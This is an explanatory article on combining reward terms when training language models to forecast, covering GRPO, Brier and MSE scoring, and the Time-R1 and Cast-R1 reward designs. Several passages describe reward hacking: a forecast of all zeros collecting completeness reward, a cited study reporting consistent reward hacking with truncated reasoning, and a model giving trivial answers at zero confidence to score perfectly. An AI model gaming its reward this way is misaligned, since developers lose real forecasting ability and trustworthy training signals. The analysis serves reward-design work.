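# Adding several rewards into one when training models to forecast: weights, scales and reward hacking

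## How models are trained to forecast with a single reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces several answers, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely next time. Developers have used this method to teach large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to solve mathematics problems and write code, and more recently to forecast. A forecast can be good or bad in several respects, so developers often score each one separately and add up the scores, usually after applying a multiplier to each. The sum is called a composite reward, and each score in it is a reward component.

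### Two forecasts and their scores

Suppose an operator has hourly readings of the oil temperature in an electricity transformer and wants the next 96 values, which cover four days. A language model takes the past readings as text and writes its forecast as text. In *Time Series Forecasting as Reasoning*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a prompt for such tasks that contains a description of the dataset, the last 96 readings with their dates, and instructions to reason first and then put a forecast of the next 96 between two answer tags. Their printed example uses a transformer's load instead of its temperature, with readings that start on 1 July 2016 at 5.827, 5.693 and 5.157. In its reasoning, the model writes that load is low at night, peaks in the morning and around midday, and has climbed over the four days. Its answer is a table that starts with 11.989 for midnight on 5 July. A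 program extracts the text between the tags, converts it to numbers and compares them with the actual readings.

The usual comparison is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the oil-temperature task covered only four hours, with true values of 20, 22, 24 and 22 degrees and forecasts of 21, 22, 22 and 23, the gaps would be 1, 0, −2 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, so the MSE would be 1.5.

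Whether 1.5 is good depends on the series. Time-R1, the model that Luo and colleagues trained, had an MSE of 5.88 on one transformer dataset, 1,354 on wind measurements and 0.0007 on exchange rates, and those figures mostly reflect the units and how much each series moves. Normalised error removes this by dividing the MSE by the variance of the true series over the forecast window. In the four-hour example the variance is 2, so the normalised error is 0.75. A flat line at the true mean of 22 degrees would score exactly 1. (No forecaster knows that mean in advance, so 1 is harder to reach than it sounds.)

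When a question asks whether an event will happen, the model answers with a probability. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates yes-or-no questions every day about the next day's events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would fall between 84 and 85°F. The model has to search the web at least once before it gives its probability. The following evening, a program looks up the outcome and computes the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the temperature falls outside the range and 0.64 if it falls inside. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

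Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the lowest score on average by stating its real belief. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 0%.

In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat the two tasks as one problem, predicting something unobserved from what was known before a cut-off, with different scores for different forms of answer. They caution that current evidence does not establish that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised models do, though Luo and colleagues report that a language model had lower error on six of nine datasets than the specialised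 models they tested. The case for a language model is stronger where the useful evidence is in news and policy announcements.

### The GRPO update

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Four answers sampled from the same prompt will usually give four different forecasts, and training changes how likely the model is to produce each of them again.

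A raw reward is a poor guide to how much to change. A reward of −0.2 would be bad on an easy question and good on a hard one. Earlier methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

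advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Say the policy answers the Dallas question four times, with 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and the temperature lands outside the band.

| Stated probability | Reward (−Brier) | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 30% | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| 70% | −0.49 | −0.28 | −1.53 |

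The four rewards add up to −0.84, so their mean is −0.21. The squares of the values in the third column average 0.0336, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.183. Dividing the third column by 0.183 gives the fourth.

The update then raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the last two, in proportion to the advantages. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the advantage depends only on the answer's total reward, and that all the answer's tokens get the same value. A sound paragraph of reasoning inside the 70% answer therefore becomes less likely along with the rest of that answer. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A clip on large changes in token probabilities and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep each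 step small.

Dividing by the standard deviation can bias a model whose answers are probabilities. Suppose it gives four answers close together, 10, 11, 12 and 13%. If the event does not happen, the lowest answer earns 0.0069 more reward than the highest. If it does happen, the highest earns 0.053 more than the lowest, almost eight times as large a difference. When the event's true chance is about 11.5%, these differences balance on average, because "no" outcomes are almost eight times as common. GRPO rescales the rewards to the same spread in both cases, with advantages of roughly ±1.3 for the highest and lowest answers. The more frequent "no" outcomes then outweigh the "yes" outcomes, and training pushes the stated probabilities towards zero.

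Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found this overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the betting site Polymarket. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. For a question on whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote in its reasoning that the chance was "almost zero" and output 0.000. When the researchers dropped the division and used only reward minus mean, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Training with GRPO may not always lead to overconfidence. Han and colleagues also used it, and their models' probabilities came to match real frequencies more closely over eight days, though that was a shorter run.

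With a composite reward, the group mean and standard deviation are calculated from the answers' total rewards. In the earlier example of the 96 oil temperatures, a developer might give up to 1 point for accuracy and up to 0.4 for completeness, with the completeness points proportional to how many of the 96 values the answer contains.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
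| A: 96 values, fairly close | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B: 96 values, rough | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| C: 48 values, fairly close | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| D: 48 values, far off | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.67 |

The mean total is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3. B and C get the same advantage, although an operator who needs four days of temperatures can use B but not C. The accuracy and completeness scores affect the update only through the total, so a developer who prefers B to C has to build that preference into the totals before the advantages are computed. How much each component influences the update is less obvious than it looks, because a component that varies widely within the group moves the advantages more than one that barely varies.

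### Why developers add terms

One reward is sometimes enough, although developers have several reasons to add others. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 event questions, with four answers per question. The only reward was the logarithm of the probability that the answer gave to the actual outcome. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, barely better than saying 50% every time, to 0.179. A model seven times its size scored 0.211 without this training.

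A program can check a mathematics answer against the key and give a reward of 1 or 0, but almost no forecast of 96 temperatures gets every value exactly right. A reward for exact matches would give all four answers zero in nearly every group, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The reward therefore has to reflect how large the errors are, and the developer has to choose how to weigh them. MSE, for example, treats one miss of four degrees as four times as bad as four misses of one degree. A developer who doubts that any single formula captures a good forecast may prefer to combine a few.

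Early in training, the model also produces answers that a program cannot score. It may leave out the tags, stop at hour 60, or write prose where a number should be. Han and colleagues, like Turtel and colleagues in the 2025 Polymarket work, give an answer without a valid probability a reward of −1, the worst possible Brier result. This works while failures are occasional, because a failed answer then scores lower than the readable answers in its group. If all four answers in a group fail, they all get −1 and the model learns nothing from them. Partial credit separates them, since an answer with 60 of the 96 values can earn 62.5% of the completeness reward and so beat one with 20.

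Format terms can also reward behavior that a forecasting score cannot measure. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent to revise its forecast of an event over successive dates, and adds a format reward to the negative Brier score. Part of the format reward depends on whether the agent calls only tools that exist and, when the agent keeps a notebook, whether the notebook agrees with the forecast.

A single error figure also gives little information about what went wrong. For the same four true temperatures, 20, 22, 24 and 22, a flat forecast of 22 has an MSE of 2. A forecast with the right shape that runs 1.4 degrees too warm throughout has an MSE of 1.96, almost the same, even though it captures the daily cycle that the flat forecast misses. A forecast with the right shape but an hour late (22, 20, 22, 24) has an MSE of 4, twice that of the flat forecast, yet an operator worried about overheating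 might well prefer a late peak to no peak at all. This is the reasoning behind rewards like Time-R1's, which adds scores for trend, seasonal pattern and the placing of peaks to an MSE term.

The wording of answers can also get worse during training, because a Brier score depends only on the final number. In the Polymarket work, the model that avoided extreme probabilities sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke off into fragments. The researchers then deducted reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations, and could add a bonus for a good explanation. Gibberish was rarer but still present in a run that used these terms on a larger set of questions.

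The policy can also earn each added term without earning the others. Reward hacking means gaining reward without serving the reward's intended purpose. Suppose three of the four oil-temperature answers look like D in the table above, with a total of 0.2 each, and the fourth writes 0 ninety-six times. The fourth earns nothing for accuracy and the full 0.4 for completeness. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the row of zeros gets an advantage of 1.73, which is larger than that of the best real forecast in the earlier group.

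Reward hacking can occur with only two reward terms. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) combines a correctness score and a formatting score. The first attempts to train on this reward used a variant of GRPO with no fine-tuning beforehand, and they led to consistent reward hacking and reasoning that stopped partway. The researchers then added a stage of ordinary fine-tuning on examples of complete reasoning before the reinforcement learning.

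## What each part of a forecasting reward measures

The reward for Time-R1 adds six scores, which measure the format of the answer, the number of values in it, the overall error, the error in the trend, the error in the seasonal pattern, and the placement of peaks and troughs. Luo and colleagues posted a first version of the formulas in June 2025 and published a revised one in November 2026 at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. The formulas below are from the first version, followed by a comparison with the published one.

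To illustrate the scores, suppose an electrical transformer's oil temperature peaks twice in eight hours, and the model forecasts the first peak but misses the second.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Forecast | 20 | 23 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The forecast is one degree too warm at hours 2 and 3, one degree too cold at hours 5 and 7, and exact at the other four. Its MSE is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The variance of the true temperatures is 1.5, so the normalised error is 0.33.

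### Format and completeness

The first score is a penalty for answers that a program cannot read:

format reward = 0 if the tags and structure are valid, −1 otherwise

The format reward trains the model to put its reasoning and its forecast between the right tags. The content between the tags doesn't affect the score, so eight correctly tagged zeros score as well as the forecast above. If every answer in a group is valid, they all get 0 and the term has no effect on their advantages. This is probably the usual case for Time-R1, because Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples of reasoning followed by a correctly tagged forecast.

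The paper calls the second score a length reward, and it counts forecast values:

completeness reward = 0.1 × (values in the forecast ÷ values required), up to a maximum of 0.1

This part of the reward is meant to get the model to write out the whole series and to speed up training. The eight-hour forecast has all its values, so it earns 0.1. If it had stopped after hour 6, it would have earned 0.075. Extra values aren't penalized, so a forecast with twelve values also earns 0.1.

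The formula doesn't specify how the other scores should treat a forecast that covers too few hours. If a program compares only the hours that the model did forecast, the model could leave out the last few, which are usually the hardest, and lose very little reward. A developer who copies this term has to decide how much to penalize missing hours.

### Overall error

The accuracy score starts from the MSE and squeezes it into a fixed range:

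accuracy reward = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3 × MSE)))

The fraction inside is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With no error, the fraction is one half and the reward is 1. As the error grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the reward approaches 0, so a single wild forecast can't produce an enormous negative score. Luo and colleagues normalise both series before they compute the MSE, though the formula doesn't show how. If they divide by the variance of the true series, the reward for the eight-hour forecast is 0.95.

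An average over all hours doesn't show when the errors occur. A forecast that is two degrees off at one hour and exact at the other seven has an MSE of 0.5, and it gets the same reward whether the error falls at the hottest hour of the day or at an uneventful hour of the night.

The published version of the paper describes a more serious weakness. It compares three 96-step forecasts: a copy of the last 96 readings, a flat line at the mean, and a real attempt to predict the next 96. Their MSEs can be so close that the model gets little signal to prefer the real attempt. If a group contains only mediocre forecasts, GRPO still gives a positive advantage to the least bad one, which may be the flat line. Luo and colleagues responded by changing the update. Time-R1 draws 48 answers to each prompt, selects 16, and gives extra weight to those that score above the average of the 16.

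They also tried other error measures in the reward, on exchange rates, air quality and stock prices. MSE gave the best results overall, followed by mean absolute error. Mean absolute percentage error and dynamic time warping helped less. Mean absolute percentage error divides each miss by the true value, so it becomes unstable when the true value is near zero. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses one series in time to match the other before measuring the distance between them, so it can give a good score to a forecast whose values come at the wrong times. The comparison may favour MSE somewhat, since MSE is also the paper's main test of a finished model.

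### Trend and season

Time-R1's decomposition reward splits each series into a slow part and a fast part and measures the error in each, to separate an error in the level from a missed daily cycle.

The program splits the series using a moving average. For each hour, it averages the readings in a window centred on that hour, and these averages form the trend. It then subtracts the trend from the series to get the seasonal part. The table below uses a three-hour window. Where the window runs past either end of the data, the program repeats the first or last reading.

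| Hour | True trend | Forecast trend | True seasonal part | Forecast seasonal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.67 | 21.00 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 22.00 | 22.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 22.67 | 23.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 22.00 | 22.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 21.00 | 20.67 | −1.00 | −1.67 |
| 6 | 21.00 | 20.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 21.33 | 21.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 21.33 | 21.00 | −0.33 | 0.00 |

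At hour 3, for example, the true readings of 22, 24 and 22 average 22.67, which leaves 1.33 of the 24 degrees as the seasonal part. The program squares the gap between the two trends at each hour and averages the squares, then does the same for the seasonal parts. Both errors come to 0.22.

Together they make up 0.44 of the total MSE of 0.5. The other 0.06 arises because, on balance, the two parts err in the same direction. So the decomposition reward mostly repeats the accuracy reward's measurement, but it sorts the error by how quickly it changes. That can help the model distinguish the previous section's too-warm and flat forecasts, which had almost equal MSEs. The too-warm forecast has all its error in the trend, and the flat one has most of its error in the seasonal part, provided the window is long enough.

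The length of the moving-average window determines what counts as seasonal. A three-hour window keeps the arithmetic short but would leave most of a daily cycle in the trend. To separate a daily cycle from the trend in hourly readings, the window has to span about 24 hours, so that the warm and cool hours cancel out. The first version of the paper mentions moving averages but doesn't give a window length. Whatever remains after subtracting the moving average counts as seasonal, even if it doesn't repeat. A one-hour spike from a faulty sensor would therefore fall mostly in the seasonal part, and the model would lose reward for failing to predict it.

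### Peaks and troughs

The last score, the structural reward, checks whether the forecast turns at the right times:

structural reward = 0.2 × (true peaks matched ÷ all true peaks) + 0.2 × (true troughs matched ÷ all true troughs)

A peak is a value higher than both its neighbours, and a trough is one lower than both. A true peak counts as matched if the forecast has a peak within a tolerance of a few steps either side. The true temperatures above have peaks at hours 3 and 7 and a trough at hour 5. The forecast has a peak at hour 3 and a trough at hour 5, but then stays at 21 degrees to the end. It earns 0.1 for matching one of the two peaks and 0.2 for matching the only trough, a total of 0.3 out of a possible 0.4.

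The structural reward mainly adds a tolerance for timing errors. MSE can penalize a forecast with a slightly late peak more heavily than one with no peak, as the late forecast in the previous section showed. The structural reward gives the late peak full credit if it falls within the tolerance.

The height of a peak doesn't affect the score, so a forecast of 40 degrees at hour 3 would earn the same credit as one of 25. Predicting peaks that don't occur doesn't lower the score, because the formula divides only by the number of true peaks. The formula also has no minimum size for a peak, so on noisy data every small wobble counts as much as the afternoon maximum. If the true series rises steadily through the whole window, it has no peaks or troughs and the formula divides by zero, so a working program needs a rule for that case.

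### Two versions of the Time-R1 reward

The published formulas differ from the first ones in three places.

| | First version (2025) | Published version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Plain sum of the scores | Weighted sum, with no weights listed |
| Constant in the accuracy formula | 0.3 | 2 |
| Trend and seasonal errors | Added with a positive sign | Mapped to bounded rewards |

The third difference is the most important because, under the first version as printed, a larger trend error means a larger reward. The eight-hour forecast would score 0.1 for completeness, 0.95 for accuracy, 0.22 for each of its two decomposition errors and 0.3 for structure, for a total of 1.79. A perfect forecast would score only 1.5, because it would have no decomposition errors to add. Dividing the two errors by the variance lowers the eight-hour forecast's total to 1.65, which is still higher than the perfect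 forecast's.

Luo and colleagues probably did not train on that sum, because it would have pushed the model towards larger errors without limit, and Time-R1's errors were low. The code probably converted the errors into rewards in a way the first paper did not describe, which is consistent with the published wording.

The change of constant is harder to explain as a writing error. With 2 in place of 0.3, the accuracy reward for the eight-hour forecast falls from 0.95 to 0.68, so the penalty for the same mistakes is more than six times as large. Either value could have been used.

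The download page for the trained model, ustc-zyt's *Time-R1 Reinforced Model Weights*, names the base model and training software and lists the model files, but it includes neither the reward code nor the weights for the reward terms. It is therefore unclear which formulas produced the reported results, and a developer who wants to reuse the reward has to choose the missing weights and the mapping for the decomposition errors.

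### Cast-R1's reward, line by line

*Cast-R1* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same laboratory, comes with a full list of reward weights. Its model forecasts in several steps. It first calls tools that compute statistics about the series, such as its variability and turning points. It then picks one of several specialised forecasting models, looks at that model's output, and writes a final forecast that may revise it. Training uses GRPO with groups of eight.

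The language model receives a single reward at the end, based only on its final forecast. The reward therefore doesn't separately measure the choice of forecasting model, because the language model's later revisions can correct the result of a poor choice or spoil the result of a good one.

To turn errors into scores, Cast-R1 uses a logarithm:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + error))

The error is normalised. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a flat line at the true mean scores 0.59. The score falls as the error grows but never reaches 0.

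The table shows the eight-hour forecast's scores under these weights, using the three-hour window from above and dividing all the errors by the variance of the true temperatures.

| Component | Weight | Result for the forecast | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | Tags present | 1 | 0.10 |
| Overall error | 0.70 | Normalised error 0.333 | 0.777 | 0.54 |
| Trend and seasonal errors | 0.05 and 0.15 | Normalised error 0.148 each | 0.879 | 0.18 |
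| Peaks | 0.10 | 1 of 2 matched | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Troughs | 0.10 | 1 of 1 matched | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.20 | | | 0.97 |

Every answer with valid tags receives a constant 0.10, so this part of the reward does not distinguish one validly tagged forecast from another. An answer without the tags gets −1 in total, however good its numbers are.

The overall error accounts for more than half of the maximum reward. Its normalised value of 0.333 gives 1 ÷ (1 + log 1.333) = 0.777, which is multiplied by 0.70 to give 0.54. The two decomposition errors are both 0.22 in this example. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.148, which the same formula converts to 0.879. Because the errors are equal, their weights can be added, and together they contribute 0.20 × 0.879 = 0.18.

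Cast-R1 allows peaks and troughs to be off by up to two steps in either direction. The true peak at hour 7 is unmatched because the forecast's only peak is four hours away. Tao and colleagues use hourly electricity prices, where two steps are two hours, and wind power readings every 15 minutes, where two steps are half an hour. The tolerance is therefore stricter on the wind data, although a wind operator may not need peaks placed any more exactly than a power trader does.

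The table also shows how much the components overlap. If the model had forecast the correct value of 22 degrees at hour 7, it would have gained 0.05 for matching the second peak, about 0.03 for the lower overall error, and about 0.01 for the trend and seasonal parts. The mistake at that one hour lowers four of the six weighted terms, so a missed peak reduces the total reward by more than the nominal weight of 0.10 on peaks suggests.

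Completeness is a factor that multiplies the score, not a bonus added to it as in Time-R1. A forecast with missing values therefore loses part of the score from its other components. The eight-hour forecast is complete, so the factor is 1 and the total stays at 0.97. Tao and colleagues state that the factor does not enforce exactly the requested number of values. A developer whose software needs exactly 24 hourly prices would have to add a separate check.

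### Rewards for the reasoning

Apart from the required tags, neither reward depends on what the model writes before its forecast. In Time-R1, "length reward" refers to the number of forecast values. In other work on language models, it often refers to the number of words or tokens of reasoning, which a developer may want to increase to encourage careful thought or reduce to save computing time.

A completeness reward and a reward for long reasoning can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose one answer has two sentences of reasoning and all 96 temperatures, and another has five pages of reasoning and only ten temperatures. The first gets the higher completeness reward, and the second gets the higher reward for long reasoning. A penalty on the total number of tokens would also favour an incomplete forecast, because 96 rows of dates and values take many tokens to write.

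Tao and colleagues describe the length term as a penalty for incomplete predictions, but when they discuss what happened without it, they suggest that it encourages efficient reasoning and keeps the model from taking redundant actions. The formula doesn't directly reward either, though it may encourage them indirectly. A response in Cast-R1 can have at most 4,096 tokens, so a model that reasons for too long could run out of room before it finishes the forecast and lose reward for missing values or missing tags.

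The reasoning does seem to affect the forecast. When Luo and colleagues replaced the finished Time-R1's reasoning on each test case with reasoning it had written for a different case, the MSE rose by 11 to 17% across three datasets. When they kept the style of the reasoning but reversed its conclusions, for example by changing a rising trend to a falling one, the MSE rose by 14 to 22%. A version they trained to forecast without reasoning did only 3 to 7% worse than the original. So misleading reasoning did more harm than having none, and most of the model's accuracy does not seem to require written reasoning.

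A reward that scores only the forecast can improve the reasoning indirectly, since reasoning that leads to better forecasts becomes more likely. But the reasoning can still be hard to follow. In a case study in the Polymarket work, Luo and colleagues found this when they used reinforcement learning without the earlier fine-tuning, although accuracy was reasonable. For the fine-tuning examples, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning after being given the true values, so that the argument would end at the right forecast. A model trained on such examples may learn to write a convincing explanation without learning how to find the answer.

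Some developers do reward particular kinds of reasoning. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *STReasoner*, work with networks of connected places, such as roads where a jam at one junction reaches the next some minutes later. Forecasting is one of four tasks they train on. The basic reward combines accuracy and format. They wanted the model to use the map of connections as well as the past readings, so they generate two groups of answers to each question, one with the map and one without. Each answer in the first group is paired with one in the second:

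reward = basic reward + bonus, if the basic reward with the map is more than β times the basic reward without it

β sets how large the difference has to be. If the condition fails, the answer gets only its basic reward.

The bonus measures whether having the map went together with a better answer, not whether the reasoning mentions the map. Two sampled answers to the same question can also differ in quality by chance, and a lucky answer would still receive the bonus. Over many questions, training seems to pick up the signal despite this noise. On the task of identifying the kind of event behind a set of readings, the advantage from having the map grew from 0.5 percentage points of accuracy at the first training step to 6.2 points at step 51.

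Rewarding the reasoning directly requires steps that a program can check. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling*, argue that progress has been slow partly because carefully prepared examples of reasoning about time series are missing. Their system, VeriTime, creates examples whose reasoning can be verified step by step, so developers can reward the process as well as the outcome. For the oil temperatures, one such step might be to say whether the past readings have a daily cycle. A model could get that right and still forecast badly, so a developer who adds a process reward has to decide how much to reward a correct step when the forecast is wrong.

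## Checking that the sum still rewards the best forecast

Adding a term to a reward can change which forecast earns the most on average. If it does, more training takes the model further from the forecast the developer wanted. A term that leaves the best forecast unchanged can speed up training or make the answers tidier without changing what the model learns to forecast. A few lines of algebra can often show, before training starts, whether a term changes the best forecast.

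### Adding a bonus to the Brier score

Suppose a model believes an event has probability q and reports p. The Brier reward is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't, so on average the model can expect

expected reward = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so the reward is highest when the model reports its actual estimate.

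Now the developer adds a bonus g(p) with weight w. The slope of the expected Brier reward is 2(q − p), and the slope of the bonus is w g′(p), where g′(p) is the rate at which g grows as p rises. At the best report the two slopes cancel, which gives

p = q + w g′(p) ÷ 2

To discourage vague forecasts, a developer might add a bonus of 0.2 times the forecast's distance from 0.5. Above 0.5, that distance grows one for one with p, so g′(p) is 1 and the best report is q + 0.1. For a model whose own estimate is 60%, the rewards are as follows.

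| Report | Expected Brier reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| 70% | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| 80% | −0.28 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

A model that believes 60% gets the highest total reward by saying 70%. Its Brier score is then 0.25 on average, the same as if it had said 50%, so the bonus has erased the accuracy it gained from what it knew. A model that believes anything above 90% does best by saying 100%. A model that believes 50% does equally well by saying 40% or 60%, and either earns more than saying 50%.

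A term that doesn't depend on p has a slope of zero, so adding it doesn't change the best report. A deduction for gibberish is usually such a term, because the model can fix its wording without changing its probability. Adding a second proper scoring rule is also safe, because both terms peak at q, and so does any sum of them with positive weights.

Even a small change to the score can stop it from rewarding a model's best estimate. If a developer replaces the squared gap between probability and outcome with the absolute gap, a model whose best estimate is 60% has an expected gap of 0.48 when it forecasts 60% and 0.40 when it forecasts 100%, so forecasting 100% earns the best expected score.

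Limits on extreme scores need the same check. The logarithmic score is minus infinity when an event happens that the model gave zero probability, so developers usually put a floor under it. *AlphaBet* tests a version that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and its appendix proves that this version is no longer proper. If an event's true chance is 0.05%, reporting zero scores about 0.0005 higher on average than reporting the true chance. This small gain pushes forecasts for rare events towards zero.

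*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) stops a similar reward from falling below −5, but its main experiments compare each forecast with a betting market's price instead of the outcome. The limit does no harm there, because a forecast that matches the price never scores below −0.69. But the forecast that scores best is then the market's price, so the model also learns to copy the market's mistakes.

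Levy uses prices because the true probability gets the best proper score only on average. The right probability of rolling a six is one in six, yet after any single roll a forecast of either 0% or 100% would have scored better. To measure the effect of this noise, Levy trained a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version's reward used the true answer, while another's used a weighted coin flip, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75% of the problems right, the second about 65%, and a model rewarded only for its format about 67.5%.

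Single outcomes therefore didn't help in that experiment. Levy later noted that the runs used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which weakens the result. Turtel and colleagues also got clear gains from outcomes alone, using 5,120 questions. With only a few hundred questions, though, single outcomes may still not help, even if the reward is highest for the best forecast.

### Format terms

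The reward in *AlphaBet* adds two format terms to the forecasting score:

reward = forecasting score + 1.0 × (answer quality − 1) + 0.5 × (tool quality − 1)

Answer quality and tool quality both lie between 0 and 1, so the format terms can only subtract from the reward. For an agent without a notebook, answer quality is the share of three checks that the answer passes: the probabilities are in a valid data format, they are all numbers, and they add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. Tool quality is the share of tool calls that name a real tool.

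The paper proves that these terms leave the best forecast unchanged if at least one of the best possible forecasters passes every check. That forecaster gets the highest possible forecasting score and loses nothing on format, so no other forecaster can get a higher total. Any forecaster with the same total must also forecast equally well and pass every check.

The assumption holds here because a model can write any set of probabilities in the required form. It would fail if a check accepted only probabilities between 5% and 95%, since a good forecaster sometimes needs to give a probability of 1%.

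The proof covers only the end point of training. Before then, the total reward can rise while the forecasts get worse. For example, an agent that makes no tool calls gets the full score for tool quality, so one that keeps misnaming its tools could raise its total reward by searching less and forecasting from less evidence.

Adding up the agent's scores for its successive forecasts of an event is also safe, because each forecast appears in only one score. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events and tested it on 230 later ones. Their Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and the outcome over all the possible answers to a question, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of questions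 where its top answer was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a second set of questions, FutureX, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

Most of the gain seems to have come from better probabilities, which the score rewards directly. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. Various readers' scores fell by only 0.011 to 0.016 when they read articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one. No experiment left out the format terms, so it is unclear how much those terms helped.

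Even when the reward favours the best forecast, the update can also train the model towards a different one. The first section described how GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushes probabilities towards zero or one, and *AlphaBet* derives the forecast that the model is trained towards instead. In a large group, that forecast gives each outcome its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards the group would get if that outcome occurred, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

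In the first section's example, rewards vary almost eight times as much after a "yes" as after a "no", so the target drops from the true chance of 11.5% to about 1.7%. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers. In a direct comparison after 39 training steps, the model had a Brier score of 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Among forecasts that were valid in both runs, the top answer was right about equally often in each.

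### When the model chooses its own answer

Some questions don't come with a list of possible answers. If a model is asked who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, it can name anyone and state its confidence that the name is right. A Brier score on that confidence has a loophole, because the model can get a perfect score by naming Napoleon and stating a confidence of 0%.

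Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen. When they trained a model on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their remedy is to add a reward for being right:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − confidence)² and a wrong one earns −confidence².

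Their theorem is that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its true chance of being right. It isn't obvious that the reward favors the likeliest answer, because an answer that is sure to be wrong still gets a perfect calibration score if the model reports a zero chance of being right.

The proof covers any proper scoring rule, with a bonus of λ for a right answer. Suppose the model switches to an answer that is slightly more likely to be right. In a few cases a wrong answer becomes a right one, which gains λ but also replaces the penalty for a wrong answer with the penalty for a right one. The switch pays as long as, at every level of confidence,

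penalty when right − penalty when wrong ≤ λ

This condition is correct, although the printed proof has a couple of sign errors. For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The same bonus is enough for the spherical score, a less common proper rule. Any rule with a bounded difference works if λ is large enough.

The logarithmic score fails this check because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. With a bonus of 1 for being right, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the alternative has less than about a 65% chance of being right. No finite bonus removes the problem, but a bonus of 10 limits it to answers with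 less than about a 0.012% chance of being right.

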